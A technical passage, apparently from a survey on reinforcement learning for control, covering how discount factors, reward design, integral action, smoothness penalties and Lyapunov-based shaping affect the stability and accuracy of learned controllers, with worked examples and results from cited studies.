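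de Priester and Sanfelice argue that algorithms often don't need a modified objective to make the deployed policy stable. They prove that the ordinary discounted objective yields practical asymptotic stability in deterministic control problems with continuous states and inputs, provided that the policy is near-optimal. Their proof treats the effects of discounting and of the network's approximation error as bounded disturbances, and uses input-to-state stability to bound the error that remains. The remaining neighbourhood shrinks to the target as the approximation error goes to zero and, subsequently, γ goes to 1.

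The theorem is compatible with the unstable examples, whose discount factors are far from 1. The engineer still has to establish that γ is close enough to 1, and the policy close enough to optimal, for a particular plant. A training run produces a return, but doesn't show how far that return is from the best possible one. The order of the two limits also matters, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that raising γ alone will shrink the neighbourhood when a network's error stays fixed.

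Postoyan and colleagues had already proved a similar result for exactly optimal inputs, assuming that the inputs can bring the cost down and that one can tell from the cost how far the state is from the target. Lee's example violates the second assumption because the cost does not depend on a growing state. Postoyan's (2021) slides present a later version that covers approximate solutions, in which the engineer first fixes a set of starting states and a final accuracy, and the theorem then gives a threshold for γ. A wider starting set or a tighter accuracy can require a higher threshold, so no single value of γ is safe for every plant and specification.

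Gaitsgory and colleagues give a bound that an engineer can calculate. Suppose that from every start some sequence of inputs keeps the cost of step t below mσᵗ times the lowest possible cost of a first step, with σ below 1. The number m allows for an initial rise, and σ sets how fast the cost then fades. Under mild conditions on the cost, the optimal loop is asymptotically stable if

γ > (m − 1)/(m − σ)

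With m = 5 and σ = 0.9, any γ above 0.976 guarantees stability. If the cost fades by only 1% per step, the bound rises to 0.9975, and γ = 0.99 no longer meets it. The loop might still be stable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

They also calculate how far a policy may fall short of the optimum. Suppose V(x) is never more than C times the lowest possible cost of one step from x. At each state, the policy's input may add up to a fraction δ of V(x) to the optimal cost, where δ must be below 1/C − (1 − γ). If C = 5, the limit on δ is 19% at γ = 0.99, 5% at γ = 0.85, and zero at γ = 0.8. An additional fixed loss near the target gives practical stability instead of exact convergence.

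These results concern plants without noise. For plants with random disturbances, Moldenhauer and colleagues prove practical recurrence, which means that failure comes late on average if γ is close enough to 1. They compare this to a walking robot on random rough ground, which is certain to fall eventually but can walk for a long time first.

The reward also affects which discount factors are safe. If the reward didn't penalize effort in the doubling plant, the optimal input would be −2x for every γ above zero. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) builds its reward from a contraction metric, a measure of distance in which neighbouring trajectories approach each other, and proves that trajectories under the optimal policy converge for any γ between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing exponential convergence can even require γ to be below a threshold,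 because a policy that plans further ahead may accept a larger error at first. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves local exponential stability under the optimal policy for a discounted cost that uses a control Lyapunov function, which some available input can always decrease.

### Whether γ = 0.99 is close enough

Even a discount factor close to 1 can give a short horizon in real time, because discounting applies per step and a step can be short. The horizon is usually measured as 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. That is 2 seconds for a controller that acts 50 times per second and 0.1 seconds for one that acts 1,000 times per second.

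Consider a plant that diverges at 2.8 per second, like the tilt of Stein's four-foot broomstick, simplified to one state. With steps of h seconds, let

x' = (1 + 2.8h)x + hu

and let each step cost x² + u². Solving the Bellman equation as before gives the following optimal loops:

| Steps per second | γ | Look-ahead | Error after one second, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 2 s | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 13 |
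| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 s | 0.13 |

At 1,000 steps per second and γ = 0.99, the optimal policy does almost nothing. The error doubles about every 0.27 seconds, compared with every 0.25 seconds without control. So raising the control rate of a working design without adjusting γ can make its optimal policy unstable.

Penalising control effort less would also solve the problem here. If the cost were x² + 0.01u², the optimal policy at γ = 0.99 would stabilise the plant even at 1,000 steps per second.

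In a plant with one state, if the uncontrolled error grows by a factor of more than 1/γ per step, the discounted optimum is stable whatever the penalty on control effort. If the error grows more slowly, a large enough penalty makes the optimum unstable. At γ = 0.99, the dividing line is growth of about 1% per step. The X-29, which no pilot could fly by hand, had a pitch error that doubled every 0.12 seconds. At 1,000 steps per second, that is growth of only about 0.6% per step, which is below the line.

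So γ = 0.99 alone doesn't determine whether the resulting loop is stable. A designer can convert the look-ahead into seconds and compare it with the time the plant needs to diverge or settle, but still has to check the loop's stability separately.

### Discount annealing

A small discount factor can be useful at the start of training, even if the final policy needs a large one. Policy gradient methods improve a policy by following the slope of its cost. On an unstable plant, an untrained policy usually has infinite undiscounted cost, so there is no slope to follow. Earlier convergence proofs for LQR therefore assumed that the designer already had a stabilising policy.

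Perdomo and colleagues remove this assumption with a method called discount annealing, which raises γ in stages:

1. Start with the policy u = 0 and choose γ small enough to give it a finite cost. For a linear plant, γ must be below 1/ρ², where ρ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude of A.
2. Run policy gradient until the policy is nearly optimal for this γ.
3. Search for a larger γ at which the new policy's cost is between 2.5 and 8 times its present cost.
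4. Repeat from step 2 until γ reaches 1, then optimise once more.

On the doubling plant, γ has to start below 1/4 for doing nothing to have a finite cost. At γ = 0.2, that cost is 5x², and optimisation gives u = −0.62x. This policy is unstable, but its cost is still finite at γ = 0.45, about 4.4 times its cost at 0.2. Optimising again at 0.45 gives u = −1.21x, which shrinks the error by 21% per step. The undiscounted cost of this policy is finite, so γ can be raised directly to 1, where the optimal input is −1.62x.

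The method works because a near-optimal LQR policy has a stability margin. A policy that stabilises the damped plant for one γ also stabilises the less damped plant for a slightly larger γ. Each stage can therefore raise γ by at least a fixed proportion, so γ reaches 1 in finitely many stages. For linear plants, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the number of stages is at most 64 · trace(P)⁴ · log(1/γ₀), where P is the Riccati solution for the undiscounted problem and γ₀ is the first discount factor. For the doubling plant, this bound is about 33,000, whereas the calculation above needed three stages.

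For smooth nonlinear plants, the proof covers only a neighbourhood of the target. Discounting the cost is also no longer equivalent to damping the plant, so the method has to multiply the next state by √γ at each step. A physical machine generally can't do this, so this version of the method has to run in simulation.

Perdomo and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a simulated cart. In 20 trials with different starting ranges, it always found a stabilising policy within nine stages. When training started from states at a distance of 0.7 from the upright equilibrium, the final policies recovered from any state within about 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the exact LQR policy of the linearised plant. At a training distance of about 0.75, some runs failed because even the damped state diverged, so policy gradient had no usable slope. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via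 Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) extends the approach to linear plants whose sensors measure only part of the state.

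## Why learned policies miss specifications that the optimum would meet

Even when the discount factor is close enough to 1 to make the optimal policy stable, training only approximates that policy. The learner estimates a policy's return from a finite number of episodes of limited length. An error that barely changes this estimate can remain after training, even if it makes the policy violate the specification.

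### Rare failures in an average

The first section gave made-up returns in which a policy with rare failures had the better average. The doubling plant, x' = 2x + u, can produce such returns. Suppose the cost per step is x², capped at 1, and control effort adds no cost. Episodes last 100 steps, and of every 1,000, 999 start at x = 1 and one starts at x = −1. The policy u = −2x reaches zero in one step from either start, for a total cost of 1. A flawed policy applies −2x when x is positive and no control when x is negative, so it diverges when it starts at −1, for a total cost of 100. Its average cost is still only 1.10. The policy u = −1.5x converges from both starts but has a total cost of 1.33, so the flawed policy ranks above it. The order reverses only if episodes last longer than about 334 steps.

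The best policy in this example is stable, but a learner that has found the flawed policy gets little information about how the two differ. For example, a batch of 200 episodes has an 82% chance of including none that start at −1.

The same problem arises when training varies the plant. Suppose every episode starts at 1, but in one episode in 10,000 the actuator has 1.6 times its usual strength. The policy u = −2x then has an average cost of 1.010, although the error grows by 20% per step with the strong actuator. Every linear policy that stabilises both plants has an average cost above 1.015. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) describes this mismatch between returns and stability boundaries, and suggests that it is one reason learned controllers generalise badly. Its example policy oscillates and drifts until the designers add stability constraints and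 conditions on the final state.

### Behaviour after the episode ends

Training episodes can be very short. In *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022) trained voltage controllers in episodes of 2,811 steps, or about 0.28 seconds, and then tested them for 10 seconds. A short episode does little harm if the plant settles well within it. But suppose a cart balances a pole while rolling at 1 cm per second, and the reward ignores the cart's position. If the cart starts at the centre of a track that extends 20 cm to each side, it hits the end after 20 seconds. In a ten-second training episode it moves only 10 cm, so training never includes that failure.

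Ending an episode when the state leaves a permitted region can reward instability. Suppose the doubling plant has a cost of x² + u² per step and the episode ends once |x| exceeds 1. From x = 0.9, doing nothing ends the episode after one step, with a total cost of 0.81. The LQR policy brings the state to zero, but its total cost is 3.43, so with no penalty for leaving, the best policy from there is to leave. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes staying worthwhile by including a positive constant in the reward at every step and stopping the reward once the state leaves the region.

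### Offsets that barely affect the return

Near the target, a quadratic cost is almost flat. In the LQR example, the optimal input is −1.62x, and an input that differs from it by d adds 5.24d² to the total cost. An error of 0.01 therefore adds about 0.0005, while the total cost from x = 1 is 4.24. To detect the error, the critic would have to be accurate to about one part in 8,000. If the policy makes the same error at every step, the state settles at 0.016 instead of zero. Each further halving of the error lowers the cost by less, so the training signal for removing the rest is weak.

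Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, measured this effect in two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car keeps its distance from the car ahead; in the other, it moves to the centre of the next lane. They compared a numerical optimiser that knows the model with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm:

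| Task | Optimiser's cost | DDPG's cost | Optimiser's final error | DDPG's final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 9.12 | 9.24 | under 0.001 mm | 27 cm |
| Lane change | 3.80 | 3.81 | 0.002 mm | 2.3 cm |

The learned cruise controller has a cost only 1.3% higher than the optimum, but it stops 27 cm from the correct distance. With this task's weights, that offset adds about 0.0001 to the cost at each step. Even if it lasted all 600 steps, it would account for less than 1% of the total cost.

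A cost based on the absolute error doesn't flatten out in this way. At an error of 27 cm, it is 56 times as large as the quadratic cost. It reduced the final error in cruise control to 3 mm, but it also produced sharp peaks in the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers would feel. Wang and colleagues got a similar improvement without large peaks by adding a penalty on the accumulated error to the quadratic cost. The two versions they tried left final errors of 7 and 9 mm.

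Unlike integral action, this penalty doesn't give the policy the accumulated error as an input, so the policy can't respond to it during operation. The simulated car ahead also drives at a constant speed. The result shows that a different reward can make the policy more accurate on the training plant, but an unexpected load could still bring the offset back. The same limitation applies to a bonus for small errors, such as the one in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025), which starts when the error falls below 0.05 and doubles by the time the error reaches zero.

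### Learned policies with an integrator

Weber and colleagues built an integrator into the policy. Their network has two outputs for each plant input. One goes directly to the plant, and the other goes to an integrator, whose running sum they add to the first. When the total exceeds the actuator's range, a correction reduces the integrator's sum, because an integrator that keeps accumulating while the actuator is saturated can cause a large overshoot.

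They trained 550 DDPG agents with the integrator and 550 without it on each of two simulated tasks. The first was to hold the voltage of a small power grid as the load changed, and the second was to make the currents in an electric motor follow a reference. They then compared the best agent of each kind with a conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller. The table gives the average square root of the error, as a fraction of the permitted range, after the transient:

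| Task | DDPG | DDPG with integrator | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid voltage | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor current | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The abstract reports a reduction of up to 52%, but these figures work out to 48% for the grid and 62% for the motor. Because the measure uses square roots, halving it means a constant error has shrunk to a quarter of its size.

The learned integrator matched the PI controller on the grid but remained far less accurate on the motor. One reason may be that Weber and colleagues did their tuning only for the grid. Another is that the learned controller integrates a network output instead of the error. Its integrator can therefore come to rest wherever that output is zero, even if the error is not, whereas a PI controller's integrator can come to rest only at zero error. The learned integrator also made training less reliable. On the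 motor, the median agent did slightly worse with it than without it.

Zhang and colleagues' set-point controller integrates the error itself, as a PI controller does, and gives the sum to the policy as an extra input. But they found that a policy trained on a single model learned to ignore the sum. The policy doesn't need it if the push on the plant is constant throughout training. For example, with a push of 0.1 on the doubling plant, the policy u = −1.5x − 0.1 removes the offset without an integrator. If the push on the real plant is 0.2, the same policy leaves an error of 0.2.

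Zhang and colleagues drew a new model at random for each training episode so that the policy would need the integrator. Their main example was a pair of water tanks, one above the other, in which a pump fills the upper tank and the controller has to hold the level in the lower one. The pump's strength varied by a factor of more than two between models, so no fixed input could hold the level in every episode, and the policy learned to use the accumulated error. They also started training from a simple, untuned feedback controller, because random inputs rarely moved the water far enough for the policy to learn which inputs hold it at different levels.

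The resulting policy reached its set-points on a real pair of tanks, even after the researchers opened a valve that drained water from the upper tank, a disturbance absent from the training models. Policies trained without the initial controller overshot and oscillated more. The study leaves open whether the closed loop is stable, so these experiments are the only evidence that it settles.

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) also adds integral action from outside the policy, because differences between the training model and the machine can leave the plasma off target even when the loop is stable.

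### Persistent oscillation

Some learned policies never settle. Quartz and colleagues observe that standard algorithms tend to bring the state close to the target and then leave it oscillating there. Their proof guarantees only practical stability for a network that approximates the optimal policy.

Whether the state converges depends on the network's error near the target. With u = −1.5x on the doubling plant, the state still converges under any policy whose input differs from this by less than half of |x|. This allows an error of almost 0.5 at x = 1, but only 0.0005 at x = 0.001. A network accurate to within 0.01 everywhere is well within the limit at x = 1 but can exceed it at x = 0.001. Training to a uniform accuracy, however high, therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, because the error has to shrink in proportion to the distance from the target.

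Quartz and colleagues estimate a linear model from data the learner collects near the target, and compute the LQR gain for that model. During training, they penalise the network if its slope at the target differs from this gain. Afterwards, they subtract a constant so that the network's output at the target is exactly zero. In four simulated environments, soft actor-critic without random inputs reached a small neighbourhood of the target and stayed there, but only their method converged to the target. Their convergence proof assumes that training can bring the policy arbitrarily close to the optimum and that the estimated gain converges to the correct one.

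Similar failures occur on hardware. Schenke and Bukarov (2024), in *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum*, trained ten DDPG agents for 30 minutes each on a real pendulum attached to a cart. All ten learned to swing it up, but one could not keep it upright indefinitely, and the cart did not always hold its reference position. The designers had given the cart's position lower priority in the reward.

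### Rapid switching of the input

A policy can hold the state near the target while its input jumps back and forth. If a cart's motor alternates between accelerations of +1 and −1 m/s² every hundredth of a second, the cart moves back and forth by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, so a reward based on its position is almost the same as if the motor were off. But the load on the motor and gears reverses 100 times per second. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that such oscillation can wear out components and cause safety problems.

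The inertia of a vehicle filters out fast changes in its commands, so smooth and jittery commands with the same average lead to nearly the same next state and nearly the same Q value. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) calls this the "flat Q-landscape problem". Penalising changes in the control input discourages jitter but can conflict with the task. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that imitate recorded movements, removing the smoothness penalties improved the success rate but raised the high-frequency share of the control input from 0.009 to 0.063.

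Researchers disagree about how well a direct penalty works. In preliminary experiments for *ZAPS-DA*, an automatically weighted penalty either failed to smooth the policy or destabilised training, so the method separates smoothing from the search for reward. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the difference between successive inputs and gradually increase the penalty's weight. They report much less oscillation, in simulation and on real robots, with no loss of task performance. The gradual increase may explain part of the difference in results, since it lets the policy learn the task before the penalty becomes strong.

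Having the policy act less often also helps. *Tune to Learn* (2026) tested policies on robots with many different settings of the low-level joint controllers. The share of settings that failed because of jitter fell from 21.8% when the policy acted 100 times per second to 5.0% at 10 times per second. A lower rate suits a robot arm whose joint controllers keep it stable between commands, but it would not suit a plant that diverges as quickly as the X-29.

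### Seven tasks without a velocity penalty

Since overshoot and oscillation involve motion, designers often add a penalty on velocity to the reward. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, tested whether it is necessary. They used the reward

r = r₀(position) − β · (squared velocity)

where r₀ is highest at the target and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0, the reward depends only on position, but the policy still receives the velocities as inputs.

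The researchers trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Four of the seven simulated tasks involve swinging up and balancing pendulums. The others are hovering with a quadcopter, reaching with a Franka robot arm, and bringing a humanoid to a stop at a target. An episode counts as a success if, at any point in its 600 steps, the system is close enough to the target and moving slowly enough. The researchers also measured the longest time the system met both conditions without a break.

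With β = 0, the Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at its middle joint, succeeded in every episode and stayed for 8.13 seconds on average. The other six tasks gave these results, which the last column compares with policies that received no velocities:

| Task | Success rate | Longest stay | Longest stay without velocity inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot (motor at the base joint) | 97.3% | 7.00 s | 0.0002 s |
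| Pole on a cart | 100% | 7.81 s | 0.63 s |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 99.9% or more | 8.88 s | 0.017 s |
| Quadcopter | 89.4% | 10.09 s | 0 s |
| Franka arm | 87.0% | 14.86 s | 11.54 s |
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 6.74 s | 5.28 s |

The policies learned to brake because overshooting leads to position errors later. In a simple example from the paper, a mass with position q and velocity v follows q' = q + v and v' = v + a, and the reward is −q². The input a first affects the position two steps later, when the position is q + 2v + a, so the best input is a = −q − 2v. The −2v term acts as a brake, although the reward doesn't include velocity.

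Large penalties made the policies worse. At the highest β in the study, the Acrobot and the double pendulum never succeeded, the Franka arm's stay fell to 1.46 seconds, and the humanoid's fell to 0.09. One cause is that squared velocity has no upper limit, so a few fast movements during exploration dominate the critic's training data. For the Pendubot at β = 1, the critic's mean squared error was about 80,000 times as large as with no penalty. Capping the squared velocity at 4 raised the stay in one training run from 0.018 to 5.72 seconds, though the run without a penalty reached 6.87.

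Another cause is that a policy can avoid the penalty by moving too slowly or stopping short of the target. The training return may not reveal this. For the quadcopter and the humanoid, returns varied fairly little across values of β, even where the success rate fell sharply.

A small penalty did help when the target left some motion free. The Franka arm has seven joints, but six numbers describe the position and orientation of its hand, so the arm can move its elbow while the hand stays still. When the reward specified only the hand, the joints were slow enough to pass the speed test 8.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% when it specified all seven joints. Adding a penalty with β = 0.001 to the hand-only reward raised the pass rate from 8.8% to 77.5%.

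Schenke and Bukarov, by contrast, included a velocity term near the upright position because their agents tended to keep the pendulum spinning. A spinning pendulum gets more reward than a hanging one each time it passes the top, though less than a balanced one, so a learner can get stuck at spinning. The two findings are compatible, because a term that the optimal policy doesn't need may still help a learner with little data to find that policy. The simulated tasks used billions of training steps, while 30 minutes on the real pendulum gave about 90,000.

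The study's success criteria are looser than asymptotic stability. They allow a pendulum to lean by up to 0.15 radians (8.6°) and move at up to 0.5 radians per second, so a small oscillation that never dies out could pass. They also allow the cart to roll at nearly half a metre per second, at which speed it would reach the end of Schenke and Bukarov's track in under half a second. Even by these criteria, the quadcopter failed in about one episode in ten.

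### Why position alone is not enough

A theorem by Zhang, Wang and Gao explains the sharp drop in the table's last column. They prove that a smooth policy without memory that receives only positions can't make the target of a mechanical system asymptotically stable unless something outside the policy damps the motion. This holds for any number of motors and any reward used in training.

The simplest case is the robot joint from the section on specifications. A torque that depends only on the angle acts like a spring, so the damping ratio ζ is zero. After the target steps from 0 to 1, the angle follows 1 − cos(ωt) and swings between 0 and 2 forever, and a stiffer spring only makes it swing faster.

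The general proof uses volume in the space of positions and momenta, where momentum is mass times velocity in the simplest case:

1. Suppose that the target were asymptotically stable. A Lyapunov function V would then exist, and around the target there would be a small region, V ≤ c, whose boundary every trajectory crosses inwards.
2. The volume that a set of states occupies would therefore shrink as the states in this region moved towards the target.
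3. Without damping, the equations of motion preserve this volume. A force that depends only on position changes the momentum of all states at the same position by the same amount, which shifts them without squeezing them together.
4. The volume can't both shrink and stay the same, so the target is not asymptotically stable.

A digital controller can make the oscillation grow, because it holds each input constant until the next measurement. If the spring-like policy has ω = 10 radians per second and acts 100 times per second on a frictionless joint, the amplitude increases by about 28% every second.

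Each condition of the theorem suggests a way to avoid its conclusion. Friction or a low-level controller can provide the damping. The Franka arm has a controller on each joint and the humanoid loses energy through contact with the ground, which is why their performance fell much less than the pendulums' when the researchers removed the velocity inputs. Memory also works, since two successive positions are enough to estimate a velocity. Schenke and Bukarov's pendulum has only position sensors, so they run a filter that estimates the velocities and passes them to the policy.

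Without any of these, more training can't help. When the policy had no velocity inputs, the double pendulum still reached the upright position at low speed in 99.5% of episodes, but it stayed there for only 0.017 seconds. This would have met a specification that required only reaching the upright position.

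## Writing the specification into the reward

A specification can also set how long the state must stay near its target, and a designer can write this requirement into the reward. *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) adds a bonus and a penalty to an ordinary reward. Their sizes are chosen so that a high enough return proves that a trajectory meets its limits on settling time and steady-state error. The method doesn't need a model of the plant.

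### A threshold for the return

The specification defines a goal region G around the target, with a radius equal to the permitted steady-state error. The state must be in G by step S and stay there through step T. De Lellis and colleagues call a trajectory "acceptable" if it meets both conditions.

The count for T starts at step 0, not when the state enters. With S = 10 and T = 20, a state that enters at step 10 may leave at step 21, after only 11 steps inside. A designer who wants at least 20 steps inside has to set T = 29.

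The method starts with any bounded base reward, such as the negative of a capped squared error. At each step, it adds a bonus b if the new state is in G, or a negative number p if the state has just left G. The bonus must be large enough that the lowest reward for a step inside G is at least as high as the highest reward for a step outside it.

Let M_out and M_in be the largest base rewards for steps that end outside and inside G. The proof calculates the highest return that each kind of failure could earn:

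1. The state never enters G. It earns at most M_out per step, so the return is at most M_out/(1 − γ).
2. The state enters G too late. The best such trajectory enters at step S + 1 and stays forever, which earns at most [M_out(1 − γ^S) + (M_in + b)γ^S]/(1 − γ).
3. The state leaves G too early. The best such trajectory is inside from step 1, leaves for the single step T and then stays inside forever. It earns at most (M_in + b)(1 − γ^(T−1) + γ^T)/(1 − γ) + (M_out + p)γ^(T−1).

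The designer picks a threshold σ, then chooses a bonus small enough and a penalty severe enough to keep all three of these amounts at or below σ. Any trajectory with a return above σ is then acceptable.

Suppose that the base reward is zero, γ = 0.9, S = 10, T = 20 and σ = 10. A trajectory that enters at step 11 and stays earns b · 0.9¹⁰/0.1, or about 3.49b, so b can be at most about 2.868. With b at that limit, the returns are:

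| Trajectory | Return |
|---|---|
| Never enters | 0 |
| Enters at step 11 and stays | 10 |
| Enters at step 10 and stays | 11.1 |
| Inside from step 1 onwards | 28.7 |
| Inside from step 1 except at step 20, no exit penalty | 28.3 |

Without an exit penalty, the last trajectory would pass easily. The penalty has to lower its return by 18.3, but discounting reduces a penalty at step 20 to 13.5% of its undiscounted size, so p must be about −135.4 or lower. With T = 29, p would have to be about −354 or lower.

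A smaller bonus makes the test stricter. With b = 1.5, only trajectories that enter by step 4 can exceed the threshold, and with b = 1 none can.

The test can also reject acceptable trajectories. For example, a trajectory that enters at step 10 and leaves for good at step 21 meets the specification, but its return is about −8.8, which is below σ.

The proof does not require G to be fixed. For tracking, G can be the set of states within a given distance of the moving reference, and the designer bounds the base reward over all states together. The settling time is then the time the plant takes to catch up with the reference. De Lellis and colleagues describe this extension in a remark, but both their experiments use fixed targets.

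### A pendulum and a lunar lander

If any policy earns more than σ from a starting state, the optimal policy earns at least as much, so its trajectory is acceptable too. For a policy that may not be optimal, De Lellis and colleagues use the learned estimate Q. If the highest Q value at the starting state exceeds σ, the policy's trajectory from that state is acceptable, provided the true return is on the same side of σ as the estimate.

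They tested this on two simulated tasks, with five independent training sessions for each. In the first, a motor had to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it. The learner used Q-learning with a table of Q values for a grid of states and torques. The pendulum had to enter the goal region within 500 steps and stay there through step 1,000. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 10,000, the bonus was about 15,200 and the exit penalty about −3.5 × 10¹⁰. All five policies met the requirements, although the region was wide enough for a pendulum at rest to lean by up to 24°.

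Returns during training got worse as the policies improved, because once a policy could reach the goal region, its random exploratory inputs sometimes pushed the pendulum out again. Leaving at step 100 lowers the return by about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ after discounting, whereas the highest possible return is about 1.5 million. De Lellis and colleagues therefore suggest pausing training at intervals, running the policy without random inputs and comparing that return with σ.

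The second task was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft with three thrusters must come to rest on a landing pad. The learner was Double DQN, which estimates Q with neural networks and reduces overestimation. The time limits were the same, and the exit penalty was about −6.9 × 10⁹. All five policies again met the requirements.

However, the simulator ended each training episode once the craft landed, so the learner never incurred the exit penalty. A craft at rest on the ground also stays there without control. The experiment shows that a deep network can learn to land in time with this reward, but not that it can learn to hold an unstable plant in place under such a large penalty.

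### How far the guarantee extends

The theorem assumes a deterministic plant. With random disturbances, an average return above σ no longer implies that each trajectory is acceptable. In the worked example, a policy could be inside the region from step 1 onwards in 35 runs out of 100, never enter it in the other 65, and still have an average return just above 10.

The guarantee also holds only from the starting state used to evaluate the return. In both experiments, the plant always started from the same state, so the results don't cover a pendulum that starts at another angle.

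Using Q to cover other starting states requires an estimate whose error is smaller than the gap between the true return and σ, but the engineer doesn't know the true return. Overestimates are the dangerous errors. For example, a trajectory that enters at step 12 and stays has a return of 9, and it would wrongly pass if the estimate were 12% too high. Q-learning converges to the correct values in theory, but this doesn't establish that a particular neural network is accurate enough after a particular training run.

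Simulating the policy avoids this problem, but a single deterministic run already shows whether the state enters on time and stays, so the return adds little. The method is therefore more useful as a training objective, because it makes the optimal policy meet the specification whenever some policy can achieve a return above σ.

Such a policy may not exist. De Lellis and colleagues give a simple test that rules out some specifications. If the state starts 10 units from the region and can move at most 0.5 units per step, no policy can arrive in fewer than 20 steps. Passing the test doesn't show that a suitable policy exists, so if training never produces a return above σ, the engineer can't tell whether the task is impossible or the learner failed.

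Even a correct guarantee holds only until step T. After that, the state may leave the region, so an acceptable trajectory need not be asymptotically stable. T can be as large as the designer likes, but the exit penalty grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ^T.

De Lellis and colleagues acknowledge that large, infrequent rewards can hamper deep reinforcement learning, and they recommend keeping the bonus and penalty as small as the conditions allow. The values they used for the pendulum were much larger than necessary. By their formulas, σ = 20 with a bonus of 30 would also work and reduce the penalty to about −7 × 10⁷.

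A higher discount factor helps more. For the pendulum's time limits, with a base reward of zero and the largest permitted bonus, the exit penalty is about 2.3 million times the bonus at γ = 0.99 and only about 1,100 times at γ = 0.999. However, learning generally takes longer when γ is closer to 1.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers more often add reward terms to speed up learning than to guarantee a specification. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policies are optimal. It adds

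γΦ(x') − Φ(x)

to each reward, where the potential Φ is a bounded function of the state, for example one that rises towards the target. Over a trajectory, the terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes γΦ(x₁), and the second contributes −Φ(x₁), which discounting multiplies by γ. Only −Φ(x₀) remains, so the return of every policy from x₀ changes by the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that no other added term of this kind preserves the optimal policies on every possible plant, apart from rescaling the reward. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) adds that, for tasks that end, the potential of the final state must not depend on the policy's actions. Designers usually ensure this by setting that potential to zero.

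Potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, so it can't repair one that is unstable. For example, even with shaping, the doubling plant x' = 2x + u still diverges under its optimal policy at γ = 0.2. The bonus and exit penalty of De Lellis and colleagues aren't potential-based, so they can change the optimal policy to one that meets the specification.

In tabular Q-learning, adding the shaping term is equivalent to starting the Q values at Φ instead of zero, as long as the rule for choosing inputs depends only on differences between Q values. The benefit of shaping therefore depends on the initial values as well as the potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this dependence on a 25-by-25 grid, even when the potential is the optimal value function.

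Other added terms lack this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards its language models write are not potential-based, and that a bonus paid at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing the task. Extra terms can also make learning harder, as Zhang and colleagues found with large velocity penalties.

### Rewards built on a Lyapunov function

A designer who wants to change an unstable optimum can reward progress towards stability directly. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, add W(x') − W(x) to the cost of each step, where W is a control Lyapunov function or an approximation of one. This looks like potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount factor. The difference matters because

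W(x') − W(x) = [γW(x') − W(x)] + (1 − γ)W(x')

The part in brackets is potential-based and doesn't affect the optimum. The last term penalizes the policy for ending the step far from the target and vanishes only at γ = 1.

The doubling plant shows the effect. With a cost of x² + u² and γ = 0.2, the optimal policies are:

| W | Optimal input | Factor on the state per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.62x | 1.38 |
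| 0.3x² | −0.89x | 1.11 |
| 5x² | −1.66x | 0.34 |

Both versions of W are control Lyapunov functions, since the input −2x reduces either to zero, but only the larger one makes the optimal policy stable. Westenbroek and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is stable at every discount factor, including zero, if every state has an input that reduces W by at least the cost of the step. The best input reduces the larger version, 5x², by more than that. Under the same condition, a policy can be further from optimal and still be stable.

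A low discount factor also reduces the data needed, which makes training on real machines more practical. Westenbroek and colleagues used γ = 0 to improve an existing controller for a four-legged robot, with W based on a crude linear model. After training on five minutes of data from the robot, the controller followed speed commands much more accurately. In simulation, their method took about 2,000 steps to reach an accuracy that took about 24,000 steps with a standard cost.

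Westenbroek and colleagues had no hand-designed W for a pole on a cart, so they trained a policy in simulation at γ = 0.999 and used its value function as W. The simulated policy worked badly on the real machine. After one 10-second run, the adjusted policy could swing the pole up, and after another it recovered from several pushes. These results don't prove that W met the theorem's condition on either machine. They say the method helps only if W is a reasonable guess, which requires a model that captures the plant's main features.

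De Lellis and colleagues object that earlier Lyapunov-based shaping guarantees convergence but not a particular settling time. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* largely answers this for an exactly optimal policy. It uses the cost

βV(x) + ρ · max(0, V(x') − (1 − λ)V(x))

where V is a control Lyapunov function. The second term charges the policy whenever V falls by less than a fraction λ. The proof compares the optimal policy with a known controller that always achieves this fall:

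1. The known controller never pays the second charge, so its total cost is at most βV(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). The optimal cost J(x) can't be higher.
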